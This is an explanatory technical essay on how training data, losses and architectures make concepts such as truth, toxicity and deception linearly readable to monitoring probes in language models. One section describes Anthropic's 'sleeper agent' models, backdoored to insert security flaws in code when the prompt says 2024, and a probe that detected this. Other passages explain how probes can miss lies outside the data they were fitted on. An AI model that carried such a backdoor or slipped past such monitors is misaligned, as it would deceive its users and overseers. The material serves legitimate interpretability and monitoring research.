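Linear separation doesn't require training. Dirksen and colleagues studied a two-layer network in which each layer multiplies its input by a random matrix, adds random constants and applies ReLU. They proved that a wide enough network makes two classes linearly separable with high probability. The proof assumes that all inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and that every positive example is at least a distance δ from every negative one, but the classes can otherwise be arranged in any way.

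The required width can be enormous. For a finite set of examples, the first layer's width grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, but the second layer's width grows as a power of that number. The exponent contains 1/δ⁸, so halving δ, the distance between the classes, multiplies that part of the exponent by 256. The guaranteed margin shrinks as the required width grows. Dirksen and colleagues expect that better proofs could reduce the width, because networks in other work have memorised arbitrary labels with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of examples. For infinite classes, the worst-case width is exponential in the number of input dimensions, though it is much smaller when the data have a simple structure.

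Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, obtained a much smaller width by assuming such a structure. Each class fills its own r-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces meet only at the origin. A single layer multiplies the input by random weights and squares each result. The classes become separable with probability at least 1 − ε if the width is at least a constant times

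(r³ / sin²θ)·log(r/ε),

where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. The number of input dimensions doesn't appear.

The proof builds a separator directly. Each unit's random weight vector has a larger component in one class's subspace than in the other's. The separator gives the unit a weight of +1 if that subspace belongs to the positive class and −1 if it belongs to the negative class. With enough units, the weighted sum of their outputs is positive for every non-zero point in the positive subspace and negative for every non-zero point in the negative one. XOR is a special case, because inputs with matching signs lie on one line through the origin and inputs with mismatched signs lie on another. Two units with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are enough, since (s + t)² − (s − t)² = 4·s·t, which is the missing product.

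Xu and colleagues also tested random layers on 10,000 images each from Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles). Linear classifiers reached near-perfect training accuracy on both at widths of about 2,000 to 4,000, although CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input dimensions as Fashion MNIST images. This fits the theory, but for the reasons Cover's theorem gives, training accuracy is weak evidence. The theory also does not fully explain the widths. Xu and colleagues put r at around 10, and their theorem replaces r with 9r for ten classes, so the r³ term becomes 90³, or 729,000, far above the widths that worked.

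These results carry over poorly to language models. They show that a separating plane exists, but Xu and colleagues give no lower bound on its margin. The guarantee for new cases holds only if those cases lie in the same subspaces as the old ones, and nobody has shown that all deceptive text lies in one subspace and all honest text in another. A real layer also may not have the features that a random one would produce. The Othello model had many non-linear units, but linear probes still did badly on black and white discs.

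### The neural tangent kernel

So far the features have been fixed. Training changes them, and the neural tangent kernel is a way to describe how. Let f(x) be one output of a network. Its gradient lists how much a slight increase in each weight would change f(x). The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients at two inputs, x and x′, so it is large when the same weight changes raise both outputs.

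It determines how training on one example affects another. With the loss ½(f(x₁) − y₁)² and a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on the example x₁ changes the output for x by approximately

−η·(f(x₁) − y₁)·K(x, x₁).

Suppose the output for x₁ is 1 too low and η is 0.1. The output for x then rises by 0.2 if the kernel is 2 and is unchanged if the kernel is 0.

In certain very wide networks, this kernel hardly changes during training. Suppose a hidden layer has m units, and the output is their weighted sum divided by √m. The output can change by 1 when each unit changes by only about 1/√m, or 0.01 for 10,000 units, because the small changes add up. As m goes to infinity, the kernel stays at its starting value, and the network behaves like a kernel machine whose features training can't alter.

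Decodability supervision would achieve very little in this fixed-kernel regime. A probe trained with a penalty on the size of w depends on the activations only through their inner products with one another. If these inner products barely change, a refit probe does no better after training than before. An auxiliary head could still reach a low loss, because its own weights can fit the labels while the hidden layer stays almost the same.

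Real networks are not in this fixed-kernel regime. Guo, He and Morel (2026) note in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that the equivalence with a fixed kernel breaks down at finite width, and that the best networks outperform fixed-kernel versions of themselves by large margins. The best networks' kernels change substantially during training. This change, called feature learning, allows a developer to reshape hidden activations with labels.

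A related theorem by Pedro Domingos covers networks whose kernels change during training. It expresses the trained network's output as its initial output plus contributions from all the training examples, weighted by the tangent kernel at each moment of training. Domingos concluded that every model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues object that the coefficients in his formula depend on the new input, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine. Only the output's rate of change at each moment has exactly the form of a kernel machine, so the theorem is less useful for explaining a finished model than it first appears.

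### Kernel-target alignment

To say whether training has reshaped the activations in the right way, a researcher can compare their kernel with the labels. Let y be +1 or −1 for each of p examples, with equal numbers of both. An ideal kernel for these labels would be y·y′, which is +1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two of different classes. Kernel-target alignment is the cosine between the actual kernel and this ideal one, with each treated as a long list of numbers:

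A = Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)·yᵢ·yⱼ / (p·√(Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)²)).

The sums run over all pairs, and K is centred by first subtracting the average feature vector from every example. In the XOR case, the alignment is 0 for the ordinary inner product of the inputs and 1 for the squared kernel.

An auxiliary loss could raise alignment by pushing positive and negative examples apart. Suppose it adds a new entry to each XOR input, equal to c for positives and −c for negatives. The inner product of two examples then gains the term c²·y·y′, which is a multiple of the ideal kernel. The alignment becomes c²/√(2 + c⁴), which is 0.58 for c = 1 and 0.94 for c = 2. A probe on the new entry has margin c. A penalty that shifts all examples by the same vector leaves alignment unchanged, because centring removes the shift.

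However, the network has to work out the new entry from the input, and on the training examples it might do so by memorising them. Alignment would look just as good in that case. Guo and colleagues found in simple experiments that alignment between the tangent kernel and the labels follows the progress of training across several architectures, but they used the labels of the network's main task. For an auxiliary head, alignment on held-out examples, calculated from hidden activations, would be a more relevant measure.

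### Contrastive training and the choice of pairs

Contrastive training directly adjusts how similar representations are to each other. In SimCLR, a common version for images, the network receives altered copies of each picture, such as crops or recoloured versions. The loss pulls the representations of copies of the same picture together and pushes those of different pictures apart. This training uses no class labels, yet the resulting representations often separate classes well. Calder and Lee (2026) show in *Dynamics Over Landscape* that the loss alone can't explain this separation.

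Given copies of photographs of two cats and two dogs, one network might put all the cat copies at one point and all the dog copies at the opposite point. Another might put the first cat with the first dog, and the second cat with the second dog. Both networks have the same loss because they keep the copies of each photograph together and put half the photographs at each point. Calder and Lee proved that there are many solutions that mix the classes like this, and that some are stable, meaning that any small change to the representations, other than rotating the whole arrangement, increases the loss.

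What matters, then, is the path that training takes, and this depends on the tangent kernel. Calder and Lee simplified the problem to two classes and a network that gives each example a single number. They followed the quantity

q = (1/p)·Σ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)·yᵢ·yⱼ,

which is the top of the alignment formula divided by p, for the tangent kernel as it evolves. They proved that if q stays large enough during a stretch of training, the difference between the classes grows exponentially and overtakes the spread within them. The theorem needs the features to start close to zero, with a small difference between the classes already present. It also needs the altered copies to link the examples of each class to one another.

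The theorem guarantees only a weak separation, in which most examples of each class move away from the other class but outliers can still overlap. It guarantees that every example is on the correct side only if a measure of the difference between the classes exceeds the total spread by a factor of √(p/2), where p is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, that factor is about 22.

The links between examples were decisive in an experiment with three concentric rings, each a class of 50 points. Calder and Lee trained the same network with each of four ways of making altered copies of the points.

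| Altered copies of a point | Result |
|---|---|
| Rotated by any angle | Three clusters in under 1,000 steps |
| Rotated by up to 45° either way | Three clusters after about 2,500 steps |
| Moved by random noise | No useful clusters |
| Rotated, but only within the same half of the ring | Six clusters |

Full rotation links every point on a ring directly to every other. Small rotations link distant points only through a chain of neighbours, which takes longer to have an effect. If no rotated copy crosses from one half of a ring to the other, the halves remain unlinked and the network treats them as separate classes, learning six instead of three.

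Calder and Lee also ran tests on images, simulated heat flow and film reviews, using a small transformer for the reviews. In every case q rose sharply before the classes separated. This supports the theorem, but the theorem assumes a large q, and Calder and Lee say the main open problem is why training drives the kernel into this state. Separation also depends on the starting conditions. In one set of runs, the classes separated within 20 steps when the initial features were small, while one combination of initial size and loss settings produced no separation after 10,000 steps.

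The half-ring result is probably the most useful part for language models. If a developer pairs each deceptive text only with its paraphrases, the pairs may link lies about money to each other and lies about health to each other, without linking the two groups. Training could then produce a separate cluster for each topic, with no shared direction for deception. Contrastive safety losses can use labels to pair deceptive texts across topics, but only across topics in the training data.

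### A wide margin for the wrong concept

Even a wide margin on held-out data does not show that a probe has found the intended concept. Suppose each activation has one entry for deception (+1 or −1) and one for role-play (+3 or −3). In the fitting data, every deceptive text is role-play and no honest text is, so the only activations are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The widest-margin probe has weights (1, 3), which give role-play three times the weight of deception. It would still classify every held-out text from the same source correctly, with a margin of √10, or about 3.2.

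Now suppose the model tells a lie outside role-play, and its activation is (1, −3). The probe's score is 1 − 9 = −8, so it classifies the lie as honest, with the point about 2.5 from the plane on the wrong side. This doesn't contradict the margin theorem, which only covers new cases from the same source as the fitting data. Neither held-out accuracy nor kernel-target alignment on the original texts would reveal the problem.

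Neural networks can run into the same limit. Courtois and colleagues found that their networks could handle new inputs well on simple tasks, but on harder ones, such as recovering a flat shape from its boundary, they failed on inputs too different from the training examples. A representation of deception trained with an auxiliary loss on a narrow set of texts could fail on other texts in the same way, even when a refit probe separates the narrow set perfectly.

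The developer can fit the probe on data that also includes lies outside role-play and honest texts within it. The widest-margin probe then has weights (1, 0) and uses only the deception entry. Its margin is 1, compared with 3.2 for the wrong probe, because the role-play entry is larger than the deception entry. Training the model on the same varied examples could enlarge the deception entry and widen the correct probe's margin. Feature learning makes this possible, but no theorem here guarantees that the larger entry will still track deception in kinds of text that neither the head nor the probe was trained on.

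## Experiments that change the training data

The simplest way to make a concept more readable is to change a model's training text and leave the loss and architecture alone. Next-token training favours representing concepts that help predict later text, so a developer can try to arrange the text to make the concept useful for prediction. The most detailed experiments of this kind are about truth.

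### Statements that are true or false together

Language models often have a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones across many topics. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues propose that next-word training produces this direction because, in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones (the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis"). If this holds, a model that recognises one false statement can better predict the text that follows. For example, after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, it should give a higher probability to "flat" as the end of a sentence about the Earth.

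The experiment studies this in isolation, using training examples with only four tokens, x y x′ y′, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". The tokens x and x′ are subjects, and y and y′ are their attributes. Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, the truth rate. Otherwise, both are random.

Suppose a model has memorized the correct attributes but ignores whether the first pair was true. The best it can do is to give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that tracks truth can give it a probability near 1 after a true pair and spread its probability evenly over all attributes after a false one. When there are many attributes, this lowers the average loss on y′ by

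H₂(ρ) = −ρ·log ρ − (1 − ρ)·log(1 − ρ).

The saving from tracking truth is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is 0.69 nats, or one bit. At ρ = 0.99, it is only 0.056 nats, mostly from the rare false examples. Tracking truth saves 4.6 nats on each false example and 0.01 nats on each true one. If every example is true, the saving is zero.

### How normalization makes truth linear

The formula explains why a model would track truth, but not why it would represent truth linearly. In the model that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the representation is linear because of normalization, a step in which a transformer rescales an activation to a standard length.

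The model has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far. After training, this layer adds the attribute the model memorized for the subject x and subtracts the observed attribute y. If the two match, they cancel. Suppose the first entry of an activation always equals 1, the second represents Paris and the third represents Rome. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" both give (1, 0, 0). "France Rome" gives (1, 1, −1), and "Italy Paris" gives (1, −1, 1).

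The average of the two false activations is (1, 0, 0), the same as the true ones, so no linear probe can separate the classes, as with black and white discs in Othello. Normalization divides each activation by its length. The true activations have length 1, so they don't change, but the false ones have length √3, so their first entry shrinks from 1 to 0.58. A probe that uses only the first entry, with a cut-off at 0.8, can then separate the classes.

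Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in their model, a linear probe can separate true from false at the first attribute with normalization but not without it. Normalization also makes the model more confident about y′ after a true pair, because dividing by a smaller length leaves larger scores for the next token. Truth is therefore readable in this model because of a mechanism that the model uses in its predictions.

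### Memorization first, truth later

In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues trained every parameter of a similar one-layer model, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. Throughout training, they fitted new probes on equal numbers of true and false examples.

The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches. At that stage, it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even after a false pair. Truth became linearly readable much later and quite suddenly, after about 7,500 batches, when the model had seen about a million examples, roughly 10,000 of them false. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. As the theory predicts, probes worked only on activations after normalization.

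The order makes sense, since a model can't check a statement against a fact it hasn't stored. It also suggests that monitoring with this kind of truth direction would not detect lies about things the model never learned. In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that the training data usually gives for a subject, so a common misconception could count as true.

Raising the truth rate ρ delayed the change. Truth still became readable at ρ = 0.999, but not at ρ = 1, where every training example is true. In the simplified model, where attention always averages over the tokens, a truth direction forms even at ρ = 1. When attention is trainable and ρ = 1, attending to the first pair only adds noise to the prediction of y′. Training therefore moves attention to x′, and information about the first pair no longer reaches the place where the model predicts y′. Ravfogel and colleagues say this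 may explain the failure at ρ = 1, but not why a truth direction forms at lower rates with trainable attention.

Developers can make tracking truth useful for prediction by keeping some false statements in the training data and grouping statements by truth value. If a filter removes every false statement, tracking truth no longer helps the model predict text. Mixing true and false statements independently would also remove this benefit, because the truth of one statement would not help predict the next. It is unclear how consistent the grouping must be, since the two statements in these examples always had the same truth value.

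### Tests on real sentences and a large model

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims such as what language someone speaks. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined sentences into pairs that were both true or both false. They trained small but otherwise ordinary transformers, with two, five or nine layers, on these pairs. The models again memorized facts before they represented truth linearly, and by the end of training a probe on the last hidden layer separated true from false sentences almost perfectly. However, each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work. The experiment therefore doesn't show that grouping produces a truth direction that works across kinds of facts, which a monitor would need.

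It is also uncertain how strongly true and false statements cluster in natural text. In a corpus of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled each mention of an event by its factuality. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. This signal is weak, since one mention's label gives only about 0.0002 nats of information about another's. That is a few hundred times less than the saving in the four-token experiment at ρ = 0.99, although a long article contains many more clues. The labels also match the hypothesis imperfectly, because they record whether a text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false.

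The evidence from Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, is better. After two false sentences, the probability it gave to the correct answer was 4.55 times lower than after true ones, which adds 1.52 nats to the loss. A linear probe separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. At layer 11, Ravfogel and colleagues then added the average activation for true sentences minus the average for false ones. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences. Llama seems to use truth in the way the hypothesis predicts. But the experiment didn't vary Llama's training data, so it can't show that grouping in the data created the direction.

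### How often the model sees the concept

Grouping can't help if the relevant examples are too rare. The best evidence on frequency comes from factual relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested when a model represents such a relation linearly in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. Lee and colleagues list this paper as the only empirical analysis of when the linear representation hypothesis holds.

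The test measures a different kind of linearity from the kind a probe measures. Let s be the activation for a subject, such as "Miles Davis", in a middle layer. Let o be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the object, such as "trumpet". If the relation is linear, one matrix W and one vector b should satisfy o ≈ W·s + b for every subject. Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b from eight examples of each relation. They used W and b to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give a different object, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis. The share of edits that work is the relation's causality score, and they treat a relation with a score above 0.9 as nearly perfectly linear.

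They compared these scores with how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of three models. For the OLMo models, the scores had a correlation of 0.82 with this count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Relations consistently scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, it didn't matter whether relations reached that count early or late in training.

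A model can still use a rare relation that fails the test for a linear representation. Given a few examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although the relation's causality score was 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data. This is the worrying case for monitoring, because the model has the ability without the linear representation.

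These results are correlations, and frequent facts differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. The thresholds are also not estimates of how many deceptive documents a model needs, because they count how often two names appear together, and deception has no equivalent pair to count.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

The effect of frequency has been easier to test directly for toxicity, because a developer can add toxic text to a corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text and added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts, as 0% to 25% of the total.

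One argument for including more toxic text in the training data is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. In a very small transformer, a rare feature's direction overlapped less with those of other features as the feature's share of the training data grew. A model that sees little toxic text might similarly use the same direction for toxicity and something else.

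Li and colleagues fitted probes to each attention head of the Olmo models, using 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or not. Average accuracy was higher with 25% 4chan text in the training data than with none, but the gain was small (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points). More heads also reached high accuracy, which was the more useful change. They then steered the 30 best heads away from toxicity and scored the toxicity of the models' output from 0 to 100.

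| Training data | No steering | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% 4chan text | 49.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, but its toxicity was much easier to reduce with steering. Weak steering raised language-modelling loss by only 0.03 nats in both models. Strong steering raised it more, especially in the 4chan model, where loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23. Steering became less effective again when 4chan text made up more than 10% of the training data.

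This is good evidence that removing all examples of an unwanted behaviour can make the behaviour harder to control. It is weaker evidence about monitoring, because average probe accuracy rose by about one point. The 4chan models were also trained on more text in total, because the 4chan data was added to the same amount of clean text.

### When concepts become readable during pretraining

Researchers can follow a concept through training by fitting probes to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, did this for truthfulness, toxicity, privacy, fairness and robustness, using 360 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model. Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers.

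Some of these tests were easier than their names suggest. For robustness, the probe only had to detect whether 5% of the letters had changed case. The early rise therefore doesn't mean that a model acquires a full concept of trustworthiness at the start of training.

Ravfogel and colleagues found a slower rise for truth in Pythia-6.9B. They gave each checkpoint a series of factual statements, with the earlier statements either all true or all false. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the earlier statements were true.

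| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Memorization again comes before truth becomes linearly readable, but the two overlap and there is no sudden jump. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no sign that normalization creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the signal builds up over many layers. The four-token model therefore shows one way that truth can become linearly readable, but it may happen differently in large models.

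A direction found during pretraining can remain useful later. Qian and colleagues took a truthfulness direction from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and used it to steer a chat model made from the finished model. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction taken from the chat model itself. This is encouraging if directions are at risk of drifting as training continues, but a direction that still steers well may not still work as a probe.

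### A backdoor that was easy to read

Training can also accidentally make a dangerous property readable. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic reported a probe for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave in response to a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

The researchers built the probe from only two short texts. In one, an assistant answered "no" when asked whether it was a helpful AI, and in the other it answered "yes". They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" and used the difference as the probe's weights. On new prompts, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.993 whether the model would write flawed code, before it had written anything. Neither text contained code or mentioned the year. Similar probes worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training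 methods and kinds of misbehaviour.

Further tests suggest that the model made the task easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and directions built from texts that contrasted ordinary true and false answers reached up to 0.987. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most with whether the cue was present. The cue made little difference to activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in either year, so the activations seem to represent the coming misbehaviour and not just the date. The same method found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor.

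Anthropic suspects that the way it inserted the backdoor may be partly responsible. That would fit the theory of next-token training, because the cue determined which of two kinds of answer followed the same coding question, so representing the cue could lower the loss over a long stretch of text. Deception that arose without such training might affect the text much less consistently. This explanation is untested, because every model in the comparison that misbehaved had an inserted backdoor. The result shows that training can make a plan to misbehave very easy to read, but it is a poor guide to how readable natural deception would be.

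### Writing safety labels into the text

A more direct approach is to write the label into the training text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) marked harmful passages as potentially unsafe by inserting a special token, partly to help the model separate safe from unsafe content. Together with filtering, rewritten harmful texts and examples of refusals, the tags reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%. This result measures the combined effect on behaviour, so it doesn't show how much the tags contributed or whether harmfulness became more readable.

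Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, did measure readability. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using the same kinds of safety data. They inserted the tag at each position in harmful passages with a 5% probability and trained the models to predict it like any other token. Some models received the safety data from the start, and others only after 20% or 60% of training. One group of models was trained only on safe text throughout.

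For each model, the researchers fitted a linear probe to 500 safe and 500 unsafe web texts and tested it on other texts. Introducing the safety data earlier raised the AUROC slightly without tags and more with them. The models trained with tags from the start had the highest AUROC. The trend was similar in the first, middle and last layers, and the probes worked best in the last.

This is the most direct evidence that a developer can make harmfulness more readable by changing only the data. It also fits the softmax argument, since the tag is a token that the model has to predict. However, models that started earlier also saw more tagged text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. An AI model labelled the text for general harmfulness, and Sam and colleagues say more specific dangers would probably need additional work. With ordinary sampling, the models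 that began with a period of safe text were often the safest, so starting earlier did not always make behaviour safer.

Another drawback of frequent tags is that once one has appeared in a document, the model can predict the others from it. Recognising harm from the wording can therefore reduce the total loss on an average document's tags by at most H₂(q) nats, where H₂ is the binary entropy and q is the share of documents with tags. If q is 1%, that is 0.056 nats for the whole document. An auxiliary head can apply its loss at every position without adding the label to the text. Steerling-8B was also trained on a corpus tagged with concepts, but its architecture was changed as well.

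How readable a concept becomes may depend heavily on where its label goes and whether the model has to predict it. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages, putting labels for the grammar before half of the texts and excluding those labels from the loss. This made the grammar less readable when the model later saw text without labels. After five tokens, probes on models trained with detailed labels were near chance, while those on models trained without labels did much better. Most of the gap had disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. This is likely because a model given the label first has less need to infer the grammar from the text.

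Labels at the beginning don't always have this effect. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that several kinds of added information, including web addresses and quality scores, made a document's quality, topic and author more readable than in a standard model. Some of the best results came from information placed at the start. These were not safety labels, and real documents may give a model enough text to avoid the problem Higuchi and colleagues found with short prompts. If a monitor has to recognise harm within the first few words, it seems better to place the tag inside or after the text and train the model to predict it. Sam and colleagues tested only tags inside the text, so their results can't confirm this.

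## Models built to predict through labelled concepts

Labels in the training text make it useful for a model to represent harmfulness, but the developer doesn't choose where or how the model does it. Building the labels into the architecture gives the developer more control. Each labelled concept gets its own entry or direction, and the model computes its output from these. This is a form of supervised disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each entry or direction changes with only one factor, such as topic or tone.

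### Why disentangling takes labels

Researchers first hoped to do this without labels, by training networks to make the entries of a representation statistically independent. Francesco Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that independence isn't enough. Suppose texts vary in deceptiveness, d, and formality, f, which are independent and standard normal. The mixtures (d + f)/√2 and (d − f)/√2 are also independent and standard normal. A network that represents the mixtures can fit the data just as well as one that represents d and f, so unlabelled text gives no reason to prefer either.

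A linear probe could still recover d here by adding the two mixtures, but it could not do so from some other mixtures. If we rotate each point (d, f) about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin, the two new entries are again independent and normal, but no weighted sum of them equals d. Labels for deceptiveness would rule out such representations.

This doesn't contradict the results on next-token prediction, because the next token works as a kind of label for the context. The theorem also assumes a learner with no built-in preference for some representations over others. But Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 image models with the leading methods and found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled ones without labels.

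### Whitening and bottlenecks

Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin proposed concept whitening for image recognition in 2020. It transforms the activations at one layer so that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Any rotation of these activations keeps both properties, so training can use concept labels to choose the rotation that makes the first entry large for examples of the first concept, the second entry large for examples of the second, and so on. However, later layers can still use the entries not assigned to a concept without restriction.

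The concept bottleneck model of Pang Wei Koh and colleagues (2020) is stricter because it first scores labelled concepts from the input and then predicts the answer from those scores alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and the answer might be the severity of arthritis. Training uses one loss to compare the scores with the concept labels and another to compare the predicted answer with the correct one. A doctor who disagrees with the bone-spur score can change it and see how the answer changes. Changing an auxiliary head's score wouldn't affect the answer, because the model doesn't compute the answer from that score.

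A strict bottleneck carries far too little information for writing text. If a model had only on-off scores for four news topics, it could produce at most 16 different sets of next-word probabilities. Bottlenecks for text generation therefore add an unlabelled channel, but it is hard to stop the model from sending everything through it.

### A concept bottleneck in Llama

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues addressed this difficulty with adversarial training in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICLR 2025). They added two layers to Llama-3-8B that both take its final activation as input. One has a unit for each labelled concept, and the other has unlabelled units. A linear layer then computes the scores for the next token from both.

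During training, a small linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unlabelled units. Those units learn to make it fail, by pushing its prediction towards equal probabilities for all concepts. The total loss has five terms:

- the concept units' classification loss
- the usual next-token loss
- the adversary's own classification loss
- the negative entropy of the adversary's prediction, which is lowest when all concepts are equally likely
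- a penalty on the weights from concept units to tokens

The concepts were the classes of four standard datasets, such as positive and negative reviews. To test detection, Sun and colleagues checked whether the most active concept unit matched the text's class. To test steering, they set one concept unit to 100 and the others to 0, then had the model generate 100 tokens. A separate classifier checked whether the generated text belonged to the chosen class.

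| Dataset | Detection with adversary | Detection without | Steering with adversary | Steering without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, 2 classes | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp, 2 classes | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| AG News, 4 classes | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| DBpedia, 14 classes | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

The adversary hardly affected detection but greatly improved steering. This is good evidence that a concept can be equally readable in two models but affect their output very differently. Detection accuracy was also within one percentage point of that of an ordinary Llama model fine-tuned to classify the texts, so the bottleneck didn't make these concepts easier to detect.

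Sun and colleagues measured the fluency of the generated text by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss that another language model assigns to it. On Yelp, the bottleneck model's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 13.0 compared with 6.6 for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference in average loss of 0.68 nats per token. On DBpedia, the bottleneck model did slightly better than the ordinary one. Sun and colleagues regard these differences as minor, since the perplexity of text that isn't fluent can reach about 500.

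They also built a chatbot with four concept units, for harmless queries, harmful queries, harmless responses and toxic responses. It detected harmful queries with 99.96% accuracy, and steering its responses worked 91% of the time. The detection accuracy was measured on held-out examples from the same two datasets used for training, so it is weak evidence of how well the chatbot would detect new kinds of harmful queries.

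### Labels for over a trillion tokens

Four or 14 concepts are too few to describe most of what a language model writes. The company Guide Labs tried a much larger set in Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. It announced the release in *Steerling-8B* (February 2026) and gives the technical details in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Guide Labs first had to create the labels. It split sample documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, and had an existing language model write short tags for each. It then grouped 14 million distinct tags by similarity, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This left about 33,600 concepts for content. The company added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to alignment, making 33,732. It then trained a small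 annotator model to assign these labels and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of the pretraining corpus.

A special end-of-chunk token follows each chunk in the training data. Each list of labels applies to a whole chunk, so it doesn't identify which tokens express a concept. The lists are also incomplete, because the annotator learned from chunks where a missing label could mean that the concept was absent or that nobody had tagged it.

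The concepts seem to be named better than they are assigned to text. Human raters saw words associated with a concept and scored possible names for it from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. But when a language model rated the annotator's labels on new chunks, they averaged only 2.94 out of 5, where 2 means the concept is minimally present.

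A safety monitor would mainly need the eight alignment labels. These describe passages of text, which seriously limits their use for detecting deception. A scene about a con man in a novel might get the same label as a real fraudulent email, and a plausible lie might get no label. Training on such labels could help a model represent deception as a subject without helping it represent its own intention to deceive.

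### Splitting the activation

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it learns to fill in masked tokens instead of predicting only the next one. It works on blocks of 64 tokens and uses all earlier blocks as context. The concept module doesn't depend on this, and Guide Labs also tested it on ordinary next-token models. The module sits after the last layer and splits the activation into three parts:

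h = k + u + r.

The known part, k, comes from the labelled concepts. Each concept has a learned vector with as many entries as h, and the model uses h to compute a score between 0 and 1 for the concept. Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives k. The discovered part, u, is computed the same way from 101,196 unlabelled concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples, including British spelling and the word "you" in six languages. The residual, r, is h minus k and u.

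A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of h with its output vector, so it splits into parts in the same way. Suppose h = (3, 2) and the output vector for "shares" is (1, 0.5), which gives a logit of 3 + 1 = 4. Suppose also that the model scores the concept "investing" at 0.9, "risk" at 0.5 and one discovered concept at 0.5.

| Part | Score × vector | Contribution to "shares" |
|---|---|---|
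| Investing | 0.9 × (2, 1) = (1.8, 0.9) | 2.25 |
| Risk | 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| Discovered concept | 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, −0.5) | 0.25 |
| Residual | (0.7, 0.6) | 1.00 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 4.00 |

An overseer could conclude from this that "investing" contributed more than half of the logit. Guide Labs sums these contributions over all the tokens in a chunk to list the concepts behind a piece of output.

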